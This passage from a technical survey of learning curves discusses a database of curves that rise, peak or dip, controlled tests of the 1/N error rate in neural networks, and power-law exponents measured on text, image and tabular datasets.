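The new database covers 28 learners with scikit-learn's default settings. Its 265 datasets come from OpenML, a public repository, and the main analysis uses a curated set of 72 that leaves out very easy problems. For each dataset, Yan and colleagues set aside 10% of the data for testing in five different ways, and each time set aside 10% of the rest for validation in five different ways, which gives 25 runs per training size. The 9% grid of sizes starts at 16 examples. The database has three versions: one with the original features, one with each feature rescaled to run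 from 0 to 1, and one with each feature standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. The computation took 600,000 processor hours.

To decide whether a curve rises, they used the following test on the validation errors:

1. Among all pairs of training sizes, find the pair with the largest increase in average error from the smaller size to the larger.
2. Compare the 25 errors at the two sizes with a one-sided paired t-test, which matches runs that share the same split.
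3. Count the increase as significant only if the p-value is below 5% divided by the number of pairs. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it is needed because picking the largest increase amounts to testing every pair.

A dataset with 2,000 training records has 56 sizes and 1,540 pairs of sizes, so an increase in error must be nearly five standard errors to count as significant. A similar test detects sets of three sizes where the error at the middle one is significantly above the straight line between the other two. A falling power law never rises above such a line, so a significant result rules one out. The curve has a peak if the error at the middle size is also significantly higher than at both of the others, and a dip if the error at the largest size is significantly higher than at some smaller one.

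With the original features, 11.1% of the curves rose somewhere, 10.3% failed the three-point test, and 14.3% did at least one of the two. Peaks occurred in 4.4% and dips in 7.1%. Standardising the features lowered the share that rose or failed the test from 14.3% to 11.2%. By the same tests, 8.1% of the curves in the older database were ill-behaved.

These percentages depend on how strict the tests are. Each of the two tests could wrongly flag up to 5% of well-behaved curves, so in the worst case chance alone could produce 10%. The Bonferroni correction makes false alarms much rarer than that, and it probably also makes the tests miss many small violations. But the t-test treats the 25 runs as independent even though they reuse one dataset, which overstates the evidence.

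The differences between learners are too large to be due to chance. The table shows the percentage of the 72 curves that were ill-behaved for some of the learners. SVM stands for support vector machine, and its sigmoid and RBF versions measure similarity between examples differently.

| Learner | Ill-behaved, original features | Ill-behaved, standardised features | Peaks, original features | Dips, original features |
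|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid SVM | 65% | 47% | 3% | 57% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 49% | 51% | 38% | 1% |
| Neural network | 29% | 7% | 8% | 3% |
| Ridge classifier | 21% | 18% | 14% | 4% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 21% | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| RBF SVM | 11% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Logistic regression | 4% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 1% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Gradient boosting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

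Linear discriminant analysis is closely related to least squares, and its error peaked when the training size was close to the number of features, as theory predicts. The true share is probably higher than 38%, because about 15% of the datasets have fewer than 16 features and the curves start at 16 examples, which is too late to show a peak in those datasets. Rescaling the features to run from 0 to 1 made the ridge classifier's curves much better behaved, with 6% of them failing a test. Standardising the features hardly helped.

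The neural network's peaks were an artefact of the software and appeared at the same training sizes on different datasets. The network trains on small batches, and at certain training sizes the last batch contains only one or a few examples. With batches of 200, for instance, a training set of 401 ends with a batch of one. Such a batch can disrupt training and raise the error at that size only. Standardising the features removed the peaks, along with the sudden drops that Yan and colleagues found by eye in some of the network's curves. They believe these drops are the first found on real datasets.

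The dips are harder to explain. Earlier work had shown that the nearest-centroid classifier can dip on artificial problems. Here it also dipped on real ones, in 6% of the curves with the original features and 19% with features rescaled to between 0 and 1. Yan and colleagues don't know why the sigmoid SVM dips so often. Even the tree ensembles, which are among the best-behaved learners, dipped badly on one dataset of board-game endgames. Some of these curves might recover if the datasets were larger.

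All the learners used default settings at every size, so we can't tell from the database how often tuned learners have badly behaved curves. The curves that passed may not follow a power law either, because the tests treat a curve as well behaved unless there is strong evidence against it. In a rate experiment, the same paired test is a quick check to run before fitting. If it finds a peak, the fit should start at training-set sizes well above the peak. If it finds a dip, the experimenter should report the curve without an exponent.

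## Controlled experiments that tested the 1/N rate

When researchers build the task themselves, they know the true function, and therefore the error floor, and can generate as much data as they like. Theory can then make a definite prediction about the curve. Few published experiments have used such tasks to test the 1/N rate, and most of those tested either the shape of the curve or its prefactor.

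### Majority and threshold tasks

In an early test in 1990, *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro measured the average error of small neural networks on four tasks to see whether it falls faster than the known bounds. Those bounds guaranteed an error of order V/N, up to a logarithm, for any learner that fits its training examples perfectly.

- In the majority task, the network sees 50 inputs that are each 0 or 1, and the correct output is 1 if more than half of them are 1.
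- In the real-valued threshold task, the 50 inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct output is 1 if their sum exceeds 25.
- In the majority-XOR task, there are 25 binary inputs and one extra binary input. The correct output is 1 if the extra input disagrees with the majority of the others.
- The threshold-XOR task is the same, except that the 25 inputs are real numbers and the extra input is compared with the threshold rule.

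A network without hidden units can represent the majority and threshold rules exactly. The XOR versions need hidden units, and Cohn and Tesauro used three because training with two was unreliable. The lowest achievable generalisation error is therefore zero in all four tasks.

Cohn and Tesauro started each network from random weights and trained it by gradient descent until it classified every training example correctly by a set margin. They then measured its error on 2,048 new cases. Every run had its own training set, test set and starting weights, so the runs were independent. For the two simpler tasks, they trained 20 networks at each training-set size from 40 to 500 examples, in steps of 20. For the XOR tasks, they trained 40 networks at each size from 40 to 1,000. The XOR curves changed shape at about 200 examples, so they fitted only the results for 200 or more examples.

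They compared two formulas for the error, an exponential A·e^(−N/N₀) and the shifted 1/N form B/(N + s) from the section on fitting. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the error against N to test the exponential, and another to the reciprocal of the error against N to test the 1/N form. They then compared the r² values of the two fits.

| Task | Sizes fitted | Runs discarded | r², exponential | r², 1/N form |
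|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 40 to 500 | 3.8% | 0.982 | below 0.98 |
| Real-valued threshold | 40 to 500 | 7.7% | 0.943 | 0.996 |
| Majority-XOR | 200 to 1,000 | 13% | 0.994 | 0.940 |
| Threshold-XOR | 200 to 1,000 | 6% | 0.959 | 0.997 |

The exponential fitted better when the inputs were binary, and the 1/N form fitted better when they were real numbers.

An r² of 0.98 can be good or bad depending on how noisy the data are, so Cohn and Tesauro also checked each fit against artificial data:

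1. Take the fitted curve and add random noise as large as the error bars on the real points.
2. Fit the same formula to these artificial points and calculate r².
3. Repeat many times to see which values of r² occur when the formula is correct.
4. Count the share of artificial datasets with a lower r² than the real data.

If the formula is right, the real data should usually fall somewhere in the middle. A share near zero means the real points deviate from the line by more than noise can explain.

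For the majority task, the share was 40% for the exponential and 6% for the 1/N form. For the threshold task it was 14% for the exponential and 40% for the 1/N form, and for threshold-XOR it was only 10% for the exponential. The check was inconclusive for majority-XOR, where the exponential did better than 40% of its artificial datasets and the 1/N form did better than 60%, despite its much lower r². This is probably due to the use of reciprocals. When the generalisation error is small, a modest relative error in measuring it becomes a large absolute error in its reciprocal, so even artificial data that follow the 1/N form scatter widely around the line.

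None of these checks rejects a formula at the usual 5% level. The stronger evidence is that replacing binary inputs with real numbers turned a curve that looked exponential into one that looked like 1/N in both pairs of tasks, with and without hidden units.

### What the design could detect

Cohn and Tesauro fixed the exponent at 1 instead of fitting a general power law, because theory predicted 1/N and they considered general power-law fits less reliable. They could therefore tell a 1/N curve from an exponential, but not from a power law with a similar exponent, because the shift s absorbs most of the difference between the exponents. If the error had fallen as N^(−0.8) or N^(−1.2) between 40 and 500 examples, without any noise, the reciprocal plot would have given an r² of about 0.997. The measured value for the threshold task was 0.996.

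They also discarded every run that had not fitted its training set after 50,000 passes through the data. They reported only the total number of such runs for each task, so we cannot tell whether failures were more common at large N. Majority-XOR had the most failures. If all of them happened in the upper half of the range of N, and those networks would have made twice as many errors, the average error there would rise by about a quarter. That could change a fitted exponent by 0.1 or 0.2, but is probably too little to turn a 1/N curve into an exponential one.

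The experiment also tested the prefactor, but only roughly. The two real-valued curves lay within a small constant factor of a bound by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. That bound is for the best possible Bayesian learner, and Cohn and Tesauro did not know whether their training method qualified as one. For the XOR networks, they had to use the number of weights as an estimate of the VC dimension. The prefactor, but not the shape of the curve, also changed when they varied how often the network updated its weights, how they coded the inputs, or how close an output had to be to the target to count as correct.

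Agreement within a small constant is still informative, because many classical bounds are far looser. Kowalczyk, Szymanski and colleagues worked out an exact curve for comparison in *Examples of learning curves from a modified VC-formalism*. Their learner separates points in the plane with a line through the origin, and the points are equally likely to lie in any direction. The worst line that fits all N training points has an expected error of exactly 1.5/(N + 1). At 50 examples this is 0.029, while the standard VC bound gives about 0.7, which is more than 20 times higher, although both fall roughly as 1/N.

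### Why binary inputs gave a faster curve

Physicists who studied learning had predicted an exponential curve when there is a gap in the possible error rates, meaning that no network has an error just above zero. Cohn and Tesauro (1992) again found exponential curves on some tasks and 1/N curves on others in a longer version of the study, *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, but they found no evidence of this gap.

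For the majority task, the gap between zero error and the smallest nonzero error rate is negligible. A network with slightly larger weights on 25 chosen inputs errs only when exactly those 25 inputs are 1, which is one case out of 2^50, an error rate of about 10^(−15). The exponential bound for finite classes from Bousquet and colleagues depends on this smallest error rate. Here the bound starts to fall only after more than 10^15 examples, so it cannot explain a curve that ends at 500 examples.

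A more likely explanation is the gap between the two classes of inputs. The sum of the inputs is a whole number, so no input has a sum between 25 and 26. A network with its threshold at 25.5 makes no mistakes if each of its weights is within about 1.9% of the same value. During training, the error therefore falls much faster than the inaccuracy of the weights. With real-valued inputs, some sums are arbitrarily close to 25, so any inaccuracy in the weights causes some mistakes.

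Later theory also predicts exponential curves in such cases. Viering and Loog describe an analysis of the realisable case that predicts an exponential curve for large N when all inputs and labels are binary and the learner uses Bayes' rule. *Exponential or Polynomial Learning Curves?* (Gu and Takahashi, 2000) treats learning as a choice between hypotheses and uses this to interpret some of the exponential curves from the 1992 study. Its theory applies to finite training sets and does not require a Bayesian learner.

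### Experiments under margin conditions

Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers*, studied how the rate depends on the number of close calls, meaning inputs for which a positive label has a probability near one half. They considered two conditions:

- Under the weak margin condition, close calls are rare but possible. This is the Tsybakov noise condition from the theory section.
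- Under the hard margin condition, there are no close calls. The probability of a positive label always differs from one half by at least some fixed amount.

They proved upper bounds on the excess error of neural networks that minimise the squared error on the training set. The exponent in the bound is always below 1 under the weak margin condition, even for very smooth problems. Under the hard margin condition, it can be arbitrarily large if the probability of a positive label is a smooth enough function of the input.

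To illustrate the theorem, they made one toy dataset with two inputs for each condition. They trained a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units for 5,000 passes through the data, on increasingly large training sets. Straight lines fitted to the test errors on logarithmic axes gave exponents of 0.77 for the weak margin and 1.62 for the hard margin. They give the range of N only on the axes of their plots.

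Both exponents are on the expected side of 1, but this is a weak test because the theorem does not give a specific exponent for either dataset. The weak-margin theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so an exponent above 1 would not have contradicted it. The experiment tested only whether the error fell faster or slower than 1/N, and did not test the prefactor.

The experiment also used the same network throughout, whereas the theorem uses a network whose width grows with N. For a fixed network that can represent the label probabilities exactly, Tepakbong and colleagues proved that the excess error falls exponentially under the hard margin condition. The curve with the exponent of 1.62 could therefore be part of an exponential, in which case its local slopes would keep rising with N.

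For the weak-margin exponent, the theorem is about excess error, but the plots show test error. If the best possible classifier also makes mistakes on that dataset, as it would if the labels are noisy, test error cannot fall below that classifier's error rate. The fit ignores this limit, so the fitted exponent is too small.

Cohn and Tesauro's results show why the hard margin is not enough without smoothness. Their labels had no noise, so the probability of a positive label was always 0 or 1 and all four tasks met the hard margin condition. The error still fell only as 1/N on the real-valued tasks, where this probability jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary and so is not a smooth function of the input. With binary inputs, a smooth function can rise from 0 to 1 in the empty space between the classes.

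### The prefactor for regular networks

The predictions for log loss are more precise than those for classification error because they include the prefactor. For a regular model with d parameters, the excess log loss should be d/(2N) when N is large. *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, by Müller, Finke and colleagues, tested this in the mid-1990s on a parallel supercomputer.

They gave a "teacher" network random weights, used it to assign probabilities to four classes for each random input, and drew each label from those probabilities. A "student" network with the same layers then learned from N of these examples by minimising the log loss. The student could represent the teacher exactly, so the lowest achievable average loss was the teacher's own. For each curve they used one teacher and 128 to 512 training sets, with up to 32,768 examples, and measured the loss on 100,000 test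 cases.

If the theory is right, plotting the loss against 1/N gives a straight line with slope d/2 at large N. The table shows the slopes when training started from the teacher's weights.

| Inputs, hidden units, outputs | Predicted slope | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 4, 4 | 44 | 47 |
| 8, 8, 4 | 54 | 57 |
| 16, 8, 4 | 86 | 98 |
| 16, 10, 4 | 107 | 104 |

The measured slopes range from 3% below the prediction to 14% above it. Differences between training sets should account for little of this discrepancy. With 108 parameters, the excess varies by about 14% from one training set to another, so an average over 128 sets is accurate to about 1%. Noise in the test loss or terms that shrink faster than 1/N may explain the rest.

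Müller and colleagues also subtracted the predicted 108/(2N) from the measured loss of the 8-8-4 network, which has 108 parameters. The remainder was constant and equal to the floor for every N above about 3,000. This check has no adjustable parameters and tests the exponent and the prefactor together over an elevenfold range of N.

Below 3,000 examples, the curve had two other regimes. Up to about 400 examples, the loss was also linear in 1/N, but with a slope of 24 rather than 54. Swapping two hidden units does not change what a network computes, and with so little data the student's hidden units did not specialise to match particular units of the teacher. The network behaved as if it had about 48 parameters. Once the hidden units began to specialise, the loss fell faster than 1/N, and adding a 1/N² term fitted the loss from about 500 to 3,000 examples.

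An experiment limited to those sizes would therefore measure an exponent above 1 even though the final rate is exactly 1/N. The asymptotic range began at about 28 examples per parameter, which is similar to the requirement for least squares. For the 16-10-4 network it began above 5,000 examples, and for a network with 12 hidden units the simulations never reached it.

Starting from the teacher's weights gives the student an advantage that no real learner has. When Müller and colleagues started the 8-8-4 student from random weights, the slope was 56, almost the same as before, but the loss approached a higher floor because the student had settled in a worse local minimum. The theory correctly predicted the rate and prefactor around that minimum, but not the floor.

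### Bayesian networks and the learning coefficient

A student with more hidden units than it needs is a singular model, so the learning coefficient λ replaces d/2 for Bayesian prediction. Levine notes that mathematicians can calculate λ by hand only for small models, so a test needs either a very simple network or a numerical estimate.

Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, measured learning curves for small networks with three inputs and three outputs. The outputs of a randomly chosen network, plus Gaussian noise, provided the training data. Averaging over the posterior of a whole network is difficult, so they approximated it:

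1. Train the whole network by gradient descent on N examples.
2. Freeze the early layers, which have either one or five hidden layers of five units.
3. Draw 1,000 settings of the last layer, or of the last two, from their posterior distribution by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method.
4. Average the 1,000 predictions and measure the excess log loss on 10,000 test cases.
5. Repeat this for 30 training sets at each N, and fit a straight line through zero to the average excess against 1/N.

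The slope of the line is the measured prefactor. The exponent was again fixed at 1, and the paper does not give the range of N. The last column of the table shows the slope for the trained network without averaging.

| Hidden layers in the frozen part | Last two layers | Slope, last two layers sampled | Slope, last layer sampled | Slope, no averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear | 9.7 | 6.4 | 10.7 |
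| 5 | Linear | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1 | ReLU | 3.1 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 5 | ReLU | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

ReLU is a common non-linear function that replaces negative values with zero. The 1/N line fit the curves fairly well, with r² between 0.89 and 0.99. In a regular model, Bayesian averaging should not change the slope at large N. In a singular model, the theory predicts a smaller slope for the Bayesian average than for a single fitted network, and the measured slopes agree with this in all four rows.

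Murfet and colleagues did not calculate λ for these networks, but we can make a simple prediction for the linear ones. The last two layers multiply the signal by two 3×3 matrices, which is equivalent to a single 3×3 matrix with nine free entries. If the frozen layers were exactly right and passed on three independent signals, λ would be 9/2, or 4.5. The measured slopes were 9.7 and 1.3.

The slope of 9.7 is probably too high because the frozen layers were trained on the same N examples, and their errors add to the loss. The slope of 1.3 may be small because five narrow layers with random weights pass on very little of the input, so few of the nine entries matter. Training on small batches of 32 examples raised the slopes from 9.7 to 36.7 and from 1.3 to 13.7. The theoretical λ does not depend on the training method, so these slopes are not clean measurements of it.

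With five hidden layers and data from a function that the network could not represent exactly, the 1/N line explained only 9% to 28% of the variance for the same three methods. The published results for small-batch training in this setting are identical to those for full-batch training, so one of the two sets is presumably a copying error.

In a separate experiment, they estimated λ directly for networks with two inputs, five hidden units and 21 parameters, trained on 1,000 examples. They sampled the parameters at several temperatures, which control how far the samples stray from the best fit. The average loss rises linearly with the temperature, with slope λ. The estimates were 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56 for true functions made of three, four and five hidden units, compared with 10.5 for a regular model of the same size.

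The increase agrees with the theory, in which simpler true functions have smaller coefficients, but it is no larger than the spread among training sets. A coefficient near 0.5, which a model with one adjustable parameter would have, is surprisingly low for functions made of three to five hidden units, so the sampler may have missed part of the posterior. Murfet and colleagues did not measure learning curves for these networks, so they did not test whether the estimated λ predicts the error.

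### Newer estimates and predictions

Furman and Lau (2024) later tested estimates of λ more carefully in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, using deep linear networks, for which there is an exact formula for λ. These networks multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row without any non-linear step, so they compute nothing more than a single matrix would, but they have many redundant parameters.

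The method samples parameters near a known solution w*, at a temperature of ln N. The average total loss of these samples exceeds the loss at w* by about λ·ln N, so dividing the difference by ln N gives an estimate of λ. The sampler uses a small random batch of data at each step, which makes it fast enough for large networks but removes the guarantee that the estimate is unbiased.

Furman and Lau tested the prefactor λ as a geometric quantity, without measuring how the error falls with N. Their estimates matched the exact values for networks with up to 100 million parameters. In small ReLU networks, where no exact value exists, the estimates agreed with those from a slower method for training sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. Their method estimates the local coefficient around one solution, which can be larger than the global λ in the learning-curve formula.

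Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, calculated prefactors that an experiment could check. The networks have one hidden layer of H units, and the true function is zero, so the outputs in the training data are pure noise. In one version, only the weights from the hidden layer to the outputs learn from data, and the hidden units keep their random weights. With K outputs, the excess log loss of Bayesian prediction is then HK/(2N) for large N. In the other version, all the weights learn. For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the predictions are:

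- 500,000/N when the hidden weights are fixed.
- At most about 13,700/N when all the weights learn, although this network has twice as many adjustable parameters.

The error falls as 1/N in both versions (b = 1), but the prefactors differ by a factor of at least 36. Watanabe proved this without running simulations. A smaller test would use one input, one output and 100 hidden units, for which his formulas give an error of 50/N when the hidden weights are fixed and 5/N when all weights are trained.

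However, such a test would need a very large N. With fixed hidden weights, the hidden units' outputs vary in H independent directions, and each direction adds 1/(2N) to the excess only when N is much larger than one over the variance in that direction. A hundred smooth functions of a single input can be closely approximated by combinations of a few functions, so most of these variances are tiny. At ordinary training sizes, the experimenter would measure a prefactor well below 50 for the fixed version.

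## Exponents measured on real datasets

On real datasets, most measured exponents lie below 1, and many lie below 1/2. Exponents close to 1 tend to appear when the model has few parameters and the training set is much larger than that number. Published measurements differ in model size, range of N and treatment of the floor, each of which can change the measured exponent.

### Digit classifiers in 1993

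In 1993, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, looked for a way to predict a classifier's error on a full database from cheap runs on small subsets. They used the training error as well as the test error. As N grows, the test error falls towards the floor c and the training error rises towards it. If both approach it at the same rate, then

test error = c + a·N^(−b)

training error = c − a·N^(−b)

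The two sum to 2c and differ by 2a·N^(−b). Plotting the logarithm of the difference against log N therefore gives a straight line with slope −b, so the experimenter can read off the exponent without knowing the floor.

Least squares behaves almost this way. Its expected training error is σ²(1 − d/N), so the floor σ² cancels exactly in the difference between test and training error. In the earlier example with 20 features, this difference has a slope of 1.06 from 160 to 320 examples, closer to the true rate of 1 than the excess risk's slope of 1.11.

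The method requires a classifier that cannot fit its training set perfectly. Modern neural networks often reach zero training error, and the difference between test and training error is then just the test error, which still includes the error floor.

Cortes and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. They trained a linear classifier with 256 inputs to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and errors measured on up to 2,560 training examples predicted the curve well, up to about 15,000 examples. They then trained a new version of LeNet, an early image-recognition network, on three sets of up to 12,000 digits, and predicted that after training on 60,000 its error would be less than half that of the original LeNet. The full training run took three weeks, and its result agreed with the prediction.

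The measured exponents fell between 1/2 and 1, the range given by theory at the time. Across three tasks, the exponent dropped from roughly 0.9 to roughly 0.6 as the error floor rose from near zero towards 0.2. Cortes and colleagues knew of no theory that explained this relation and suspected that the limited number of inputs caused it. Worst-case bounds for classification change in the same direction, from 1/N when some classifier is perfect to 1/√N when none is.

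### Neural networks for text, speech and images

In 2017, Hestness and colleagues used about 50 years of processor time to measure learning curves for larger networks. They shuffled each dataset and trained on subsets that doubled in size over a range of two to three orders of magnitude. For each subset size, they searched for the network size that gave the lowest validation error, so the networks grew with the data. They then fitted a power law with no constant term to the lowest error at each subset size.

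| Task | Error measure | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Log loss | 0.066 |
| Predicting the next character | Log loss | 0.094 to 0.095 |
| Translating German to English | Share of wrong words or word pieces | 0.128 |
| Recognising speech | Share of wrong characters | 0.299 |
| Classifying images | Correct class is not the top guess | 0.309 |
| Classifying images | Log loss | 0.35 |
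| Classifying images | Correct class is not among the top five guesses | 0.488 |

They summarise their results as a range from 0.07 to 0.35, which leaves out the last row. The three image rows come from the same networks and data, so the exponent depends on the error measure as well as the task.

Changing the network affected the exponent much less. Three word-predicting network designs had exponents within about 1% of each other, although doubling the number of layers in one raised the loss by 1.5%. In character prediction, changing the optimiser lowered the loss by about 5% and left the exponent almost unchanged. In image classification, the power law held only above about 25 images per class, and below that the networks did little better than guessing.

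In an experiment closer to the theory's setting, Hestness and colleagues trained translation networks of two fixed sizes, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, and included an error floor in the fit. The exponents were 0.36 and 0.30, more than twice the 0.128 for networks that grew with the data. The fixed-size exponents describe how fast error approaches the network's own floor, whereas the 0.128 describes how fast it approaches zero.

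Hoiem and colleagues included an error floor in every curve they fitted in their 2020 study of image classifiers. Most of the curves covered 25 to 400 images per class, with 16 trained networks at the smallest size and one at the largest. The exponents ranged from 0.21 to 0.84. The fitting procedure mildly penalised exponents far from 0.5 and allowed only values between 0.01 and 0.99, so it could not have produced a rate of 1/N or faster.

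The fitted exponents are also unstable. For a 50-layer network trained from scratch on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, the fit gave an exponent of 0.35 and a floor of −2%, which is impossible for an error rate. Fixing the exponent at 0.5 gave a floor of 9%. The two fits predicted almost the same error at 400 images per class, 27.7% and 27.8%. The results list another network twice with identical settings, once with an exponent of 0.28 and a floor of 41%, and once with 0.22 and 36%, probably because one fit left out the largest training size.

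Hoiem and colleagues noticed that large exponents tend to come with high floors, the opposite of what Cortes and colleagues found. In such fits, a higher floor can be offset by a larger exponent, which could produce this pattern by itself. The 1993 method of Cortes and colleagues is less affected by this trade-off because it estimates the exponent from a difference in which the floor cancels.

### One protocol, 127 people

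In July 2026, Ding published a much larger study of ordinary tabular data, such as census, banking and medical records. Each of 127 graduate students received three of 18 datasets and the same written protocol. The datasets had between 303 and 53,940 rows. The protocol was as follows:

1. Set aside 20% of the rows for testing, using the same random seed as everyone else.
2. Train each method on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining rows, keeping its settings fixed.
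3. Measure the test error at each size. For classification, this is the probability that the model ranks a random negative case above a random positive one. For regression, it is the square root of the mean squared error, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome.
4. Fit c + a·N^(−b) to the seven points.

The students trained 11,536 models and produced 1,648 fitted curves. Ding reports exponents only for fits with an R² above 0.7, which leaves 1,417. The table omits Lasso, for which only 65 fits met this threshold.

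| Method | Fits used | Median exponent | Middle half of the exponents | Share of all fits with R² above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 380 | 0.33 | 0.16 to 0.47 | 88% |
| Support vector machine | 306 | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.63 | 95% |
| Boosted trees | 380 | 0.48 | 0.35 to 0.72 | 92% |
| Linear or logistic regression (classification only) | 161 | 0.83 | 0.51 to 0.87 | 90% |
| Ridge regression (regression only) | 125 | 1.65 | 0.75 to 1.65 | 48% |

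The median over all methods is 0.495. Ding attributes the ridge figure to poor fits. On one dataset of house prices, the ridge error rose for part of the range, a rise the formula cannot describe.

The other methods rank roughly in the order expected from theory. Logistic regression has a fixed number of weights, which is the case where the 1/N results apply. A boosted model with the usual default settings is limited to 100 small trees. A random forest's trees split until they fit their training rows, so the model grows with the data, as in the smoothing methods whose rates are slower than 1/N.

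A method with a small exponent can still perform well. With all the training data, boosted trees had the lowest error on half of the datasets and random forests on a third.

### How far to trust the tabular exponents

The 1,648 fits cover 80 combinations of dataset and method, each repeated by about 20 people who used the same split and seed, so the fits are not independent measurements. In 13 of the 71 combinations with at least five people, everyone got the same exponent. The average spread between people is 14%, or 16% without these 13 cases, and it is 25% for support vector machines.

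A different random split would add more variation, which this design cannot measure. On the small heart dataset, a measured error of 0.10 would have a standard error of roughly 0.04, and everyone who worked on that dataset had the same deviation.

The seven training sizes cover a hundredfold range, but four of them lie within a factor of four of each other. With a true exponent of 1/2, a fitted floor and noise of 10% of the excess at each size, the standard error of the exponent is 0.08. Without the smallest size, 1%, the standard error rises to 0.20. So most of the information about the exponent comes from the smallest training set, where a power law is least likely to hold. In eight of the 18 datasets, that set has 12 rows or fewer.

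Ding kept the settings fixed at every training-set size. Tuning them lowers the error but can raise or lower the exponent. In the earlier box example, it lowered the exponent from 1 to 2/3. The measured exponents are therefore not necessarily lower bounds on what proper tuning could achieve, although Ding describes them that way.

To save time, the students trained support vector machines on at most 10,000 rows in the classification tasks. On the three largest classification datasets, the last three training sizes exceed that cap, so the curve could hardly fall over that part of the range. This raises the fitted floor.

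The exponent also depends on how the results are summarised. When Ding fitted one exponent per method to all the datasets together, the exponent was 0.71 for support vector machines, compared with a median of 0.46, and 0.70 for linear models, compared with 0.83. Boosted trees and random forests changed less, to 0.56 and 0.29. Exponents differ even more between datasets. For logistic regression, the fits that combine everyone's points give 1.05 on a bank's marketing records and 0.56 on census records, although both datasets have about 45,000 rows.

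There is good evidence that exponents on such data are usually well below 1 for tree-based methods, since two families of these methods, each tested on all 18 datasets, both show this. The evidence for any particular value is much weaker.

### Exponents predicted from the training data

The exponent can also be estimated without a test set. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) did this in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* with a PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bound, an upper limit on the error that holds with high probability. The bound applies to a learner that starts from a probability distribution over classifiers, discards those that make any training error, and picks one of the rest at random.

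Let P(S) be the probability that a classifier drawn from the starting distribution labels all N training examples correctly. For a small error, the bound is approximately

error < (−ln P(S) + ln N + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)) / (N − 1)

where δ and γ are the allowed chances of failure, through an unlucky training set and an unlucky pick. For large N, the first term usually dominates.

The bound has the same exponent as the error itself, for the following reason:

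1. When one more example arrives, P(S) shrinks by the share of the surviving classifiers that get it right. If the error rate at that point is small, −ln P(S) grows by about the error rate.
2. After N examples, −ln P(S) is therefore about the sum of the error rates along the way.
3. If the error is a·N^(−b) with b below 1, this sum is about a·N^(1−b)/(1 − b).
4. Dividing by N gives a bound of a·N^(−b)/(1 − b).

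The bound is then twice the error when b is 1/2 and ten times the error when b is 0.9. When b is 1, the sum grows as ln N and the bound falls as (ln N)/N, so the bound again exceeds the true error by a logarithmic factor. Step 1 also requires the chance of error to be spread fairly evenly over the inputs. If it isn't, the constant changes but the exponent stays the same.

Valle-Pérez and Louis compared the two exponents for 19 network architectures on five image datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to photographs. They merged each dataset's classes into two and trained every network until it made no training errors. For the bound, they approximated P(S) by treating the network as infinitely wide. They then fitted straight lines without a floor to the test error and the bound on logarithmic axes.

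The exponents clustered by dataset and differed less between architectures. The exponents from the bound correlated well with the measured ones, but their absolute values did not match, probably because of the approximations in P(S). On two datasets, simple fully connected networks had clearly different exponents from the other architectures, and the bound reproduced this. The curves for CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, were not clean power laws.

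The agreement is more than a coincidence, because the bound never uses the test set or the trained networks. The predicted exponent does not come from theory alone, though, because Valle-Pérez and Louis had to compute P(S) from the real labels at several training sizes. The computation grows as N³, which limits the method to about 100,000 examples.

### Rare situations

Part of the gap between these exponents and 1 comes from fits without a floor, which underestimate the exponent. But the image and tabular fits with a floor also mostly gave exponents below 1, so there must be other causes.

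One candidate is that real data contain many rare situations. In the memorising model from the theory section, the learner knows the answer to every situation it has met and errs on all others. Hutter and Novikov both worked out its error when the situations follow a power law. Let situation k occur with probability

p_k = ζ·k^(−(1+β))

where β is positive and ζ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β means a heavy tail, in which rare situations together make up a large share of the total. The exponent follows in four steps:

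1. After N examples, the learner has not yet met situation k with probability (1 − p_k)^N, or about e^(−N·p_k). The expected error is the sum of p_k·e^(−N·p_k) over all situations.
2. The learner has almost certainly met any situation with p_k far above 1/N, and has probably not met one with p_k far below 1/N. The boundary is the situation K with p_K = 1/N, which gives K = (ζN)^(1/(1+β)).
3. The error is roughly the total probability of the situations beyond K, which is (ζ/β)·K^(−β).
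4. Substituting K shows that the error falls in proportion to N^(−β/(1+β)).

With β = 1, the exponent is 1/2. It is 0.09 for β = 0.1 and 1/3 for β = 1/2, and even β = 9 gives only 0.9. Replacing the sum in step 1 by an integral gives the prefactor as well:

error ≈ ζ^(1/(1+β)) · Γ(β/(1+β)) / (1+β) · N^(−β/(1+β))

where Γ is the gamma function. For β = 1, this is 0.69/√N, or an error of 6.9% after 100 examples and 0.69% after 10,000.

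Hutter checked the approximation by fitting power laws to the exact expected curves. He got exponents of 0.501 for β = 1 and 0.091 for β = 0.1, almost exactly as predicted. He also used the word frequencies in the first 20,469 words of a book. A word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, which corresponds to β close to 0. More than half of the distinct words appeared only once. The error of a learner that memorises a label for each word fell with an exponent of 0.246 over the first 1,000 examples. At larger N the error fell faster than this power law, because the list of words is finite and the learner eventually sees them all.

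In this model, the error can fall much faster than 1/N only if the number of situations is finite. If p_k falls exponentially with k, the total probability of the unmet situations is about a constant divided by N, so the exponent is 1. Hutter proved that if p_k falls faster still but never reaches zero, the error is at least a constant divided by N for infinitely many N.

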